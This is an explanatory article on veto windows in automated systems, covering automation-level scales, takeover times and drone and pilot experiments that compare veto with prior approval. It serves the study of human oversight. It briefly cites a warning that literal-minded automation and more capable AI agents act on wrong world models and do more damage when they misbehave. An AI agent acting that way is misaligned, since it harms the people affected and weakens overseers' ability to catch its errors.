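# Human veto windows over automated action and whether the oversight is real

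## What an execute-unless-vetoed design is

In an execute-unless-vetoed design, an automated system announces an action, waits for a set time, and then carries it out unless a person stops it. This waiting period is the veto window. The design is attractive where decisions come fast or in large numbers because it lets a person intervene without making the system wait for approval.

For example, an operator in a water utility's control room might see a message that pump 3 will shut down. A counter beside it runs from 30 to zero, and her only button is marked Stop. If she presses it, the pump keeps running. If she does nothing, whether because she agrees or because she is on the phone, the pump shuts down. She cannot pick another pump or ask for more time.

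*Plan or not* (2014) describes an experiment with a milder form of the same arrangement. A robot searched a building in a simulated rescue while its human partner watched through the robot's camera. After each action, the robot beeped and gave the partner 10 seconds to respond. One version of the robot could plan. It highlighted its next action and carried it out if the partner stayed silent. The other version could not plan and kept waiting. With both versions, the partner could choose any available action from a list, which gave him more control than the pump operator had. The two versions looked similar on the screen, but the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two responses to silence, because the robots also differed in whether they could plan.

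Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods under limited conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists five steps in the supervisor's role: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. With a veto window, the supervisor has to monitor and intervene before a countdown ends. The US National Research Council's chapter *Supervisory Control Systems* describes such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do, and adds that the operator matters only at rare, unpredictable moments.

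Writers on automation usually sort such arrangements by the person's place relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the second term to management writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One of them, Frederick Taylor, wrote in 1911 that managers should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. In the 1970s, researchers on supervisory control gave the assistant's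 job to a computer.

### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale that places a veto among its alternatives comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. It lists ten ways to divide a decision between operator and computer. Later writers often copy a shortened version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that version and adds a right-hand column showing what happens if the person does not respond.

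| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
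| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

The veto sits at level 6, the only level at which silence and objection lead to different outcomes and silence means yes.

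The wording of that level has changed. In the 1978 table, as later writers usually reprint it, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The shortened version gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) includes an option to veto before implementation but does not mention time.

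The later wording is a weaker guarantee. "Plenty of time to stop it" ties the window to what the person needs, while "restricted" means that the machine limits the time, which may or may not be enough. A half-second window would satisfy the later wording but not the earlier one. Neither version gives a number, though, and we can't tell from the change whether engineers shortened the windows in real systems. The new wording may be a by-product of editing, since the original table ran to three pages and most reprints condense it to ten lines. The date of the change is also uncertain, because Dekker and Woods print the "restricted time" wording in a list adapted from Sheridan's 1976 and 1992 publications.

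### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number for a whole system hides a lot, as Sheridan and others pointed out, because designers can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

At the water utility, sensors collect pressure readings and a program filters which ones reach the screen. The program infers a leak from the readings and decides to shut down pump 3. The operator comes in only at the fourth function, execution, when she has 30 seconds to press a button that stops the shutdown. The vendor can still truthfully advertise that a person can stop every action.

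The usefulness of that button depends heavily on the first two functions. If the screen shows only "leak detected, pump 3 will shut down", the operator can check the program's conclusion only against her memory of other days. If it also shows the raw pressure curve, she can notice that a single sensor has failed. Both designs are level 6 at the point of execution, but the operator's work is quite different in each. The partner in the robot experiment was in the same position, because everything he knew about the building came through the robot's camera.

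### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6, one of nine on the scale, is a change of kind, and that talk of being "in" or "on" a loop obscures this. They define the two terms causally instead of spatially. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of that process can produce an effective output without the person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process interferes, produces an output without that contribution, but in at least one possible run the person intervenes and prevents, changes or overrides the result. By these definitions, someone who must approve an action before it happens is in the loop, while someone who can only veto it is on the loop.

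The definitions apply to individual processes, and one machine can run several. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks its driver to confirm each lane change (she is in the loop), picks its own detours unless she overrides them (she is on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for her to intervene. She has no real-time veto over the braking, even if the dashboard has a button for it. A veto window that closes before a person can react therefore does not put anyone on the loop in this sense.

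Timing also separates a veto from later review. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous when the person can intervene before an output takes effect, even if that means holding a batch of decisions overnight. It is asynchronous when the person reads the record afterwards and can change only future behaviour, and anticipatory when the person sets the limits of permitted action in advance. A veto window is synchronous by definition. By contrast, in the study reported by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. By the time a tutor objected to an answer, the student had already read it.

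An operator who watches the countdown, agrees and lets it run has made no causal difference to this shutdown. Baum and Laux hold that her silence still counts for something, because she would have stopped the action had it been wrong. But nobody can tell from a log of button presses whether she considered the decision or wasn't paying attention.

Baum and Laux conclude from the causal distinction that human oversight proper belongs on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case is a working part of the process, and if he clicks out of habit he oversees nothing. It does not follow that a veto is better than an approval step. A doctor who studies every scan before signing is surely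 overseeing the machine in the ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux allow one person to be both a part of the process and its overseer. Their conclusion depends largely on how they define "overseer", and a veto holder who is unprepared or inattentive does not meet that definition either.

Others use the terms "control" and "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for real-time intervention and "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the event, so in their terms a veto window is a control. Statutes also have their own definitions.

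In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to classify these systems differently. They model the machine as a program that can pause to ask a human a question, and they count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output. A person who can only let the process run or halt it therefore never receives a real question, and the machine computes the same function whoever monitors it. They call this trivial monitoring, though they acknowledge that the ability to stop the machine can be crucial for safety. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice affects the output.

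Chiodo and colleagues group an approver who has a yes-or-no choice with an operator who has a stop button, because neither can influence the content of the action. Baum and Laux separate the two by what happens when the person does not respond. A full description of a veto design needs to state both what happens if the person does not respond and whether they can do anything other than stop the action.

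### Missed vetoes and wrong vetoes

A supervisor with a veto can make two kinds of error. She can let a wrong automated action through, which is a missed veto, or stop a correct one, which is a wrong veto. At the utility, a missed veto lets the system shut down a healthy pump and cut off the water, while a wrong veto keeps a pump running into a burst main.

These invented figures show the trade-off between missed vetoes and wrong vetoes. Suppose a system announces 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong. An attentive supervisor vetoes 16 of the wrong actions and 49 of the 980 correct ones. She makes 53 errors, of which 4 are missed vetoes and 49 are wrong vetoes. A supervisor who sleeps throughout makes only 20 errors, all missed vetoes, and 98% of the outcomes are right. The attentive supervisor does better than the sleeping one only if the 16 wrong actions she stopped would have done more harm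 than blocking the 49 correct ones. This requires a missed veto to do, on average, a little over three times as much harm as a wrong one. Judging a veto design therefore requires some estimate of that ratio.

The default also determines what happens when the supervisor isn't paying attention. If the supervisor is asleep at level 5, the system performs none of the 20 wrong actions and none of the 980 right ones, and someone notices within the hour. At level 6, the system performs all 1,000 actions and appears to be running well.

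### What a level leaves out

The main complaint about level scales is that they specify who holds authority but not the mental work of using it. Dekker and Woods argue that such a list leaves open how the human should decide whether to intervene, when to do so and when to back off. They distinguish an anomaly, which is a deviation in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the deviation is not handling it well. An alarm can flag an anomaly when a reading crosses a threshold, but to judge an exception the supervisor must understand what the automation is already doing about the problem and whether it will succeed. The timing is also difficult, because the evidence improves with waiting while the chance to act shrinks.

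They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants at the Dutch firm Hoogovens. Supervisors there could see little of the automatic process and did not know how a manual correction would interact with the one the system was already making. They often let problems escalate. The supervisors had the authority to intervene, and no one could have predicted from any level on the scale that they would hold back.

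Manheim and Homewood argue that the weakness comes from the model behind the scale, a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that the levels divide up deciding and acting while most of the known failures arise in orienting, where a person makes sense of what she sees. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard for automation reflects a similar concern. It requires an active role for users at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system passively. A stop-only veto does badly by that standard. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects instead to the scale's single dimension, which implies that more automation always means less human control. He would rate the two separately and aim for high values of both.

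Defenders answer that the scale was never meant to tell designers which level to choose. The 1978 report described a range of design options and offered no procedure for choosing among them, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Parasuraman and colleagues make human performance the primary test for that choice. A designer picks a type and level of automation, then evaluates how it affects the operator's workload, skills, monitoring and situation awareness (understanding of what is going on and what comes next). In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replies to the researcher David Kaber's doubts about using the scale in design. He defends a trade-off model, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens the human response when the automation fails, and he claims that simplifying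 the model in some respects and elaborating it in others meets some of Kaber's concerns.

That defence is partly right. The model gives a designer reason to expect that moving from level 5 to level 6 will save effort on ordinary days and do some harm on bad ones. But it doesn't help the pump operator use her 30 seconds, and two systems at level 6 can differ in nearly everything that determines whether she uses them well: the length of the window, the readings on the screen, and how often the program has been wrong before.

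## What the supervisor must do before the window closes

Six things must happen within the pump operator's 30 seconds. She must notice the message, recall what the station was doing before it appeared, look for evidence independent of the program's conclusion, judge whether the shutdown is right, and press Stop. The stop command must then take effect before the shutdown begins.

Looking for independent evidence is the easiest of these steps to skip. Suppose the program has inferred a leak from one faulty sensor. Rereading its message won't reveal the fault, so the supervisor has to check a second sensor or phone someone near the pipe. The phone call alone could take longer than the countdown. If she skips the check, she can still press Stop in time, but she is guessing or relying on the same reading that misled the program.

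The supervisor has no control over the final step, in which the command crosses a network and the pump controller acts on it. If that step takes 4 seconds, a press with 3 seconds left on the counter comes too late, so she has 26 seconds to act rather than the 30 shown on the screen.

### Measured times from automated driving

Researchers have repeatedly timed a similar response in automated driving. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film until the system reaches its limits and signals her to take over. The time budget is how long she has before the system disengages. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the driver's response into perceiving the signal, processing the information, choosing a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and acting.

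*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that 520 mean or median takeover times, collected from 129 studies, average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The task makes a large difference. In two studies near the extremes, drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

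Some of the research covers single steps. For noticing, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times. For taking in the situation, Liang and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. They also note that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes across scenarios, which suggests that most of the variation lies in the mental steps. Building a full picture takes longer. When people watched traffic clips of different lengths and then reconstructed the scene, their sense of how many cars were around kept improving until the clips lasted between 7 and 12 seconds.

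Measurements of takeover time also stop early. Liang and colleagues count up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Schwarz, in a paper on takeover requests, cites data suggesting that a driver returning from highly automated driving needs about 15 seconds to regain control, and up to 40 seconds before the car is fully stable.

The times for noticing and physically responding probably transfer best to a veto, though pressing one button is easier than steering. The time for judging the situation transfers badly. A driver who gets a takeover request already knows that she must act, and she can see much of the evidence she needs through the windscreen. The pump operator has to work out from instruments whether anything is wrong at all, when the program has just reported that its action is right. Two or three seconds is therefore close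 to the least time the operator could need, and a poor guide to how long she usually needs.

The driving data also have weaknesses. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that participants knew they were in an experiment, that some people were much slower than the averages, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Most of the studies used simulators, and results from real cars can differ substantially. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

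Takeover times are also skewed, with mostly fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. A window equal to the average time would be too short for many people. Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

### A simple model of the window

A rough formula brings the steps together:

P(stop a wrong action) = P(look) × P(judge correctly once looking) × P(T ≤ W)

T is the time the supervisor needs after the announcement for her stop to take effect, and W is the length of the window. P(look) is the chance that she looks at the announcement.

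The following values are invented but not unreasonable for a control room. Let P(look) be 0.8 and P(judge correctly) be 0.7. Let T follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 12 seconds and a spread (σ) of 0.5. This distribution has the same long tail of slow responses as the driving data, and about one in twenty responses takes more than 27 seconds. The chance of finishing in time is Φ(ln(W/12)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

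| Window | Chance of finishing in time | Share of wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4% | 2% |
| 10 s | 36% | 20% |
| 20 s | 85% | 47% |
| 30 s | 97% | 54% |
| 60 s | over 99% | 56% |

The Patriot air-defence system gave its operators about 10 seconds to veto a launch. With these values, a 10-second window stops 20% of wrong actions, a 30-second window stops 54%, and a 60-second window stops 56%. No window can stop more than 56%, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Beyond 30 seconds, the designer gains more by getting the supervisor to look more often or by giving her better evidence than by lengthening the window.

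The formula makes short windows look better than they are, because it keeps the chance of judging correctly at 0.7 whatever the length of the window, and people judge worse when they hurry. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time take over quickly but poorly, because they overreact. If the 10-second window cuts the chance of a correct judgement from 0.7 to 0.5, the supervisor stops 14% of wrong actions instead of 20%.

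In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list three common ways people cope with time pressure: working faster, concentrating on the information that seems most important, and ignoring some information altogether. In their experiment, 16 people matched missiles to missions, with an automated planner available on request. In one of two five-minute scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the planner were twice as high in that scenario as in the other.

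Overall performance did not drop significantly, so haste does not always do visible harm. But relying on the planner was sensible because its solutions always met the hard constraints. When an automated action is wrong, the machine the supervisor might rely on is the one that made the mistake.

The formula's second flaw has the opposite effect. It treats T as independent of W, but people take longer when they have longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments and then tested 26 drivers under no time pressure. Their drivers took substantially longer than those in the literature. Zhang and colleagues quote mean takeover times from the review of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Measuring T with a 30-second window and applying it to a 10-second one would therefore underestimate how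 many people finish in time. People are faster in a shorter window partly because they dawdle less, which doesn't reduce accuracy. But they may also skip the check of independent evidence and make more mistakes. Only a test at the intended window length can show how these two effects balance.

A window can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U in which results improve as the time budget rises above what a driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. In that case, P(look) in the formula would fall as W grows. The formula also assumes one announcement at a time. When several windows are open at once, part of each passes while the supervisor is dealing with another.

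### What passive monitoring adds to the time

The operator's second step, recalling the situation, is often slower if she has only been monitoring, because she doesn't already have the situation in mind. An operator who has been watching automation is slower or worse at stepping in when it fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave a navigation task to an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The operators' awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the loss of awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who watched a program work out why the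 pressure fell this morning may have to reconstruct what the numbers meant, even if she saw the same ones as an operator who worked it out herself and remembers the reasons.

This lost understanding lengthens T. We can't infer from a navigation experiment how many seconds it adds in a control room, but the model shows that the delay matters most when the window is short. If rebuilding that understanding raises the median from 12 seconds to 18 and the spread stays the same, the 10-second window stops about 7% of wrong actions instead of 20%, while the 30-second window stops 47% instead of 54%.

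Later work mostly points the same way. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, participants recovered less well from an automation failure when the automation had also been carrying out the task. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern a conundrum: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cautions that few studies had systematically varied the degree of automation and that their results were somewhat mixed.

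The effect can also be small. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching lights and gauges for deviations. In one condition, a computer found and identified ground targets and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots took 3.28 seconds to respond to a deviation in the first condition and 3.81 seconds in the second, although they had less to do in the second. Neither time differed significantly from the time in fully manual flight.

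Hancock's pilots also caught nearly every mistake the automated targeting made, but this is weak evidence that people monitor well. Each automated trial lasted six minutes, and he had told the pilots beforehand that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. A warning like that brings P(look), the probability that the person checks, close to 1, but an operator in the seventh hour of a quiet shift doesn't get one.

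### Choosing the moment to intervene

The supervisor must act quickly, but she must also judge when she knows enough to act. Dekker and Woods tested how hard this is by asking four air-traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to work through incidents under proposed rules. Aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only for exceptions.

In the incident described in most detail, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio. It has just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports have also failed. Nobody knows how high it is or whether it will land at the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

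One controller proposed taking every incoming aircraft under direct control and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would suddenly make them responsible for every aircraft, and that the spacing might be twice what was needed. Someone suggested making every pilot announce each manoeuvre first, but a busy controller would get too many messages to handle. Taking over only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and free traffic in the same airspace, which could make matters worse. A general warning was not much use when nobody could say what the aircraft would do. In the end a controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" and another remarked that the incoming pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

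Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers deciding when to intervene. If they intervene early, they can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them based on little evidence, which disrupts traffic flow. If they wait for better evidence, they have to take detailed control of a few aircraft in a situation that is already going wrong.

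An exercise with six people and a static radar picture can't show how often controllers would fail. The group also had no hard time limit, and Dekker and Woods wanted them to explore as many possibilities as they could. Their failure to agree is more telling in one respect, because they weren't rushed. Dekker and Woods also claim that neither training nor experience could remove the dilemma. They may be right, but the group was meeting a new set of rules for the first time, so their disagreement is weak evidence for that claim.

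A veto window, which the controllers did not have, spares the pump operator the problem of interrupting an action halfway. As long as the action has not begun, a stop at second 25 works as well as one at second 5, so she can use nearly all her time to gather evidence. But if there really is a leak, it gets worse while she checks.

Dekker and Woods argue that automatic flags don't remove the dilemma of when to intervene, because designers must still choose a threshold and typically set it too early or too late. A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether the problem is serious, while a less sensitive one alerts the controller only when the situation is already deteriorating. The designer of a veto system makes the same choice in deciding when the program should announce an action. Waiting for more data gives the operator better evidence but, if the action can't wait, less time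 to use it.

Experience may not teach supervisors when to intervene either. Practitioners told Dekker and Woods that a late intervention often ends in a close call, after which controllers start to step in earlier. But an early intervention removes the conflict before anyone can see whether it was real. The controllers get no evidence that they needed to act, so they may drift back to intervening late, until another close call.

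### Why silence is ambiguous

The aircraft in that incident could at least transmit a code signalling that its radio had failed. A system with a veto window gets no such code from its supervisor. When the counter reaches zero without the system receiving a veto, she may have checked the action and agreed. She may also have left the desk, been busy with another alarm, or still been comparing sensors. The announcement may never have reached her screen. She may even have pressed Stop over a broken link and believe the pump is safe while the controller shuts it down. The system receives no input in any of these cases, so it acts in all of them.

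Silence during the window proves little. Under the model's earlier figures, 20 of every 1,000 actions are wrong, so an announced action has a 2% chance of being wrong before the window opens. If the operator also stops 5% of the correct actions, that chance falls to about 1% after a silent 30-second window, but only to about 1.7% after a silent 10-second one. If she was out of the room, it stays at 2%. The system cannot distinguish these cases without some other sign that she was there and looking. If a supervisor never objects to anything, her silence provides no information, however carefully she reads.

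This matters most when the program is wrong about its surroundings. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods return to an old warning about literal-minded automation, which can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, and so takes actions that would be right if the model were right. Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents, arguing in a set of slides that more capable agents will do more damage when they misbehave. The program at the water utility is literal-minded. If a broken sensor falsely indicates a leak, the program will announce the shutdown and count down as it would for a real leak. Unless someone presses Stop, it receives no information that would distinguish the false leak from a real one.

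## Veto compared with prior approval in experiments and in use

Requiring approval protects the pump when the operator is away from her desk, because the system cannot act without her. It is less clear that approval helps her catch more wrong actions than a veto would when she is there. The few experiments on this question are small and partly contradictory.

### An experiment with four armed drones

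*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) describes a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment more fully. Nine of the 12 were officers or cadets, and everyone trained for at least 90 minutes. Each person then completed two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets per session. The quieter session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a failing drone, and the busier one had 13.

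Three people used each of four versions of the software. The manual version listed the schedule in a table, and the passive version drew it as a coloured timeline. The active version added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. In these three versions, the operator armed and fired every weapon.

The fourth version, called super-active, was a veto design. It armed and fired automatically once a drone had reached its target within the scheduled time. Up to 30 seconds before each arming and each firing, a box beside the drone's timeline showed the target, the action and a countdown. The operator could stop the action from the box.

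The veto mattered when headquarters cancelled a target. A red message appeared in a chat window with a sound, but the computer did not act on it and would still strike the target unless the operator used the veto box or deleted the target from the drone's plan. Each operator could expect about three cancellations in the busier session and two in the quieter one.

Operators earned a score between 0 and 1,000 for hitting the right targets and checking the damage, minus penalties. Scores across all sessions averaged 734, with a standard deviation of 234 and a range from 122 to 1,000. They were clearly lower in the busier session (p = 0.001), while the differences between versions fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.076). In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the active group (p = 0.032), but not higher than the manual or passive groups. The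 active group did badly mainly because its members kept asking for later deadlines and lost track of more urgent tasks.

The veto group's drones also spent the least time waiting for attention, an expected benefit of letting a machine proceed by default.

The high scores depend partly on the penalty for mistakes. Participants lost 45 points for destroying a cancelled target, as many as they gained for correctly destroying an average target. In a real war, a cancelled target might be a position that friendly troops have just occupied. A heavier penalty would have lowered the manual group's scores most, followed by the veto group's.

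### Did the veto make operators complacent?

The 12 operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busier session and one in the quieter, a significant difference (p = 0.034). Cummings and Mitchell point out that the veto group destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups, although it scored highest on understanding the current situation. They infer that its members were complacent and let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. They suggest that this may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

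The data give little support to this reading. Mitchell and colleagues report p = 0.878 for the effect of the software version on wrong strikes. If the version made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large nearly nine times in ten. The manual group did worst, although it had no automated firing and so could not have grown complacent about it. The 2005 report includes this result in its conclusion, but its executive summary mentions only the veto group's errors.

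The published figures also allow a rough reconstruction of each group's errors. Three people with five cancellations each gave the veto group about 15 chances to hit a cancelled target. Mitchell and colleagues count 13 correct cancellations in that group, which leaves two errors. They also rank the manual group worst and put the passive and active groups level with the fewest. The split of the busier session's seven errors that best fits all this is:

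| Version | Who fires | Wrong targets in the busier session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | 3 |
| Passive | The operator | 1 |
| Active | The operator | 1 |
| Super-active (veto) | The computer, unless stopped | 2 |

If this is right, the evidence for complacency is that three people with a veto hit one more wrong target than three people with a timeline.

The result isn't evidence that vetoes are safe, either, because an experiment this small could hardly have detected even a large effect. If a veto doubled the chance of hitting a cancelled target from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 cancellations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold. At five cancellations per person, that means 40 people in each group instead of three.

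The claim that the veto group understood the situation best is also shaky. Cummings and Mitchell attribute it to questions that operators answered during the session. But according to the 2005 report, the researchers dropped those answers because the answers disagreed with observers' ratings. The ratings produced the same p-values that the later paper reports for the questions. One of the two ratings for current understanding measured how long drones loitered at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Letting the computer fire by itself removes one common cause of such loitering, so the veto group could score well without understanding more.

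The veto operators answered chat messages about as slowly as the manual group, which Mitchell and colleagues take as a sign that they had little attention to spare. Their report suggests that the veto operators had to work harder mentally to keep up with actions they were not carrying out. Slow answers could equally come from people who had stopped concentrating, but overload explains the errors at least as well as complacency does.

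The two groups also failed in different ways. Manual operators hit cancelled targets by firing at them, while veto operators did so by failing to stop the computer. Mitchell and colleagues classify both as errors of commission, meaning wrong actions, although the veto operators' part was an omission. Combining the two makes sense for counting the damage, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. A confirmation prompt, for example, might make a manual operator reread the orders but would not help a veto operator who never looked at the box.

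The veto group used the veto box for only five of its 13 correct cancellations. For the other eight, operators deleted the target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign of real understanding. Deleting a target also let operators act as soon as the message arrived instead of waiting for the countdown. The last 30 seconds were therefore a backstop for people who could change the plan earlier, whereas an operator with only a stop button has to do all her work in that time.

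### Approval against veto in other simulators

The drone experiment did not test approval, which is level 5 of the automation scale. Mitchell and colleagues left that level out because they considered it similar to level 6, the veto, so the experiment lacks the comparison that matters to anyone choosing between the two. Both publications treat the active version as the closest to management by consent, but its suggestions were about the schedule, and its operators fired by hand. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about approval.

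Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared veto with prior approval in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). One operator controlled up to four simulated aircraft during a search for targets, either manually, by approving the automation's proposals, or with a veto over them. The experimenters also varied how reliable the automation's advice was. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), report that performance was clearly better with approval than with manual control or a veto. Cummings and Mitchell report that approval also gave the best situation awareness.

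According to Cummings and Mitchell, a 2004 follow-up by Ruff, Calhoun and others found no difference between the levels, unlike the first study, which favored approval over a veto. Cummings and Mitchell also object that both studies applied one level of automation to everything from steering to mission planning. Approving steering corrections as well as weapon releases is a different job from approving only the releases, so neither study can show which approvals helped.

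*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews experiments in which Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory went on to vary the level of automation separately for each task. In an early experiment, people took longer to choose routes when the automation did more, because they were checking advice they knew to be imperfect. In a later one, operators at the higher level of automation missed a routing error after a run of reliable trials. The automation's reliability affected performance less at the lower level, where operators did more of the work themselves. The two levels do not correspond neatly to veto and prior approval, but the contrast suggests that a supervisor's recent experience with the automation can matter as much as which of the two arrangements is used.

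A common compromise is to require approval for dangerous actions and allow a veto over routine ones. In these experiments, operators assigned imaging tasks to aircraft and then planned the routes. They did better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to confusion about which setting was in force. Mixing approval and veto could cause similar but more dangerous confusion, because silence would block an action on one screen and release it on the next. These studies did not test that mixture, and it would be worth testing before anyone relies on it.

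People also differ in which arrangement they choose. When operators could set the automation level for analysing images, strongly extraverted participants tended to pick the highest level, where the system acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones tended to pick a middle level that waited for their consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong, but it comes from a single experiment, and preferring a setting does not show that a person supervises better with it.

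Letting software choose the level of automation has a different problem. In another experiment, a program raised or lowered the automation of the image task according to the operator's performance. Scores tended to be better when the automation did more, so the program raised the level more often than it lowered it. Operators ended up at high levels, where Ruff and Calhoun expected complacency to be more likely. The researchers then changed the rule to make lowering easier. The same difficulty applies to any comparison of veto with approval, because a good score at a high level may reflect the automation's competence on ordinary cases without showing whether the person would catch a bad one.

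### How approval fails

Approval requires a person to act, but a person can approve something without understanding it. Olson and Sarter tested this with airline pilots in their 2001 paper *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*. Thirty pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation would carry out a sound instruction inappropriately.

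The pilots often missed the conflict and let the proposed action go ahead, especially when they had little time. They were worst at noticing faults in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. Similarly, an operator at the water utility might read "isolate pump 3", agree with its purpose and approve it without realising that the program will also close a valve that feeds the hospital.

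A veto holder can make exactly the same mistake. The two arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the supervisor does not look, and even that depends on her habits. In the earlier model of the veto window, where she looks 80% of the time and then judges correctly 70% of the time, a 30-second window stops 54% of wrong actions. Suppose instead that the system waits for her approval, however long she takes:

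- If she leaves a proposal pending whenever she hasn't looked at it, a wrong action goes through only when she looks and misjudges it. That happens 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3), so she stops 76%.
- If she clicks "approve" on proposals she hasn't looked at, she stops only 56% (0.8 × 0.7), almost the same as with the veto.

On these figures, approval loses nearly all of its advantage over a veto once she clicks by habit, but the system still waits for her every time. A manager may also trust a record with an approval beside every action more than a log of expired countdowns.

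### Coding agents in daily use

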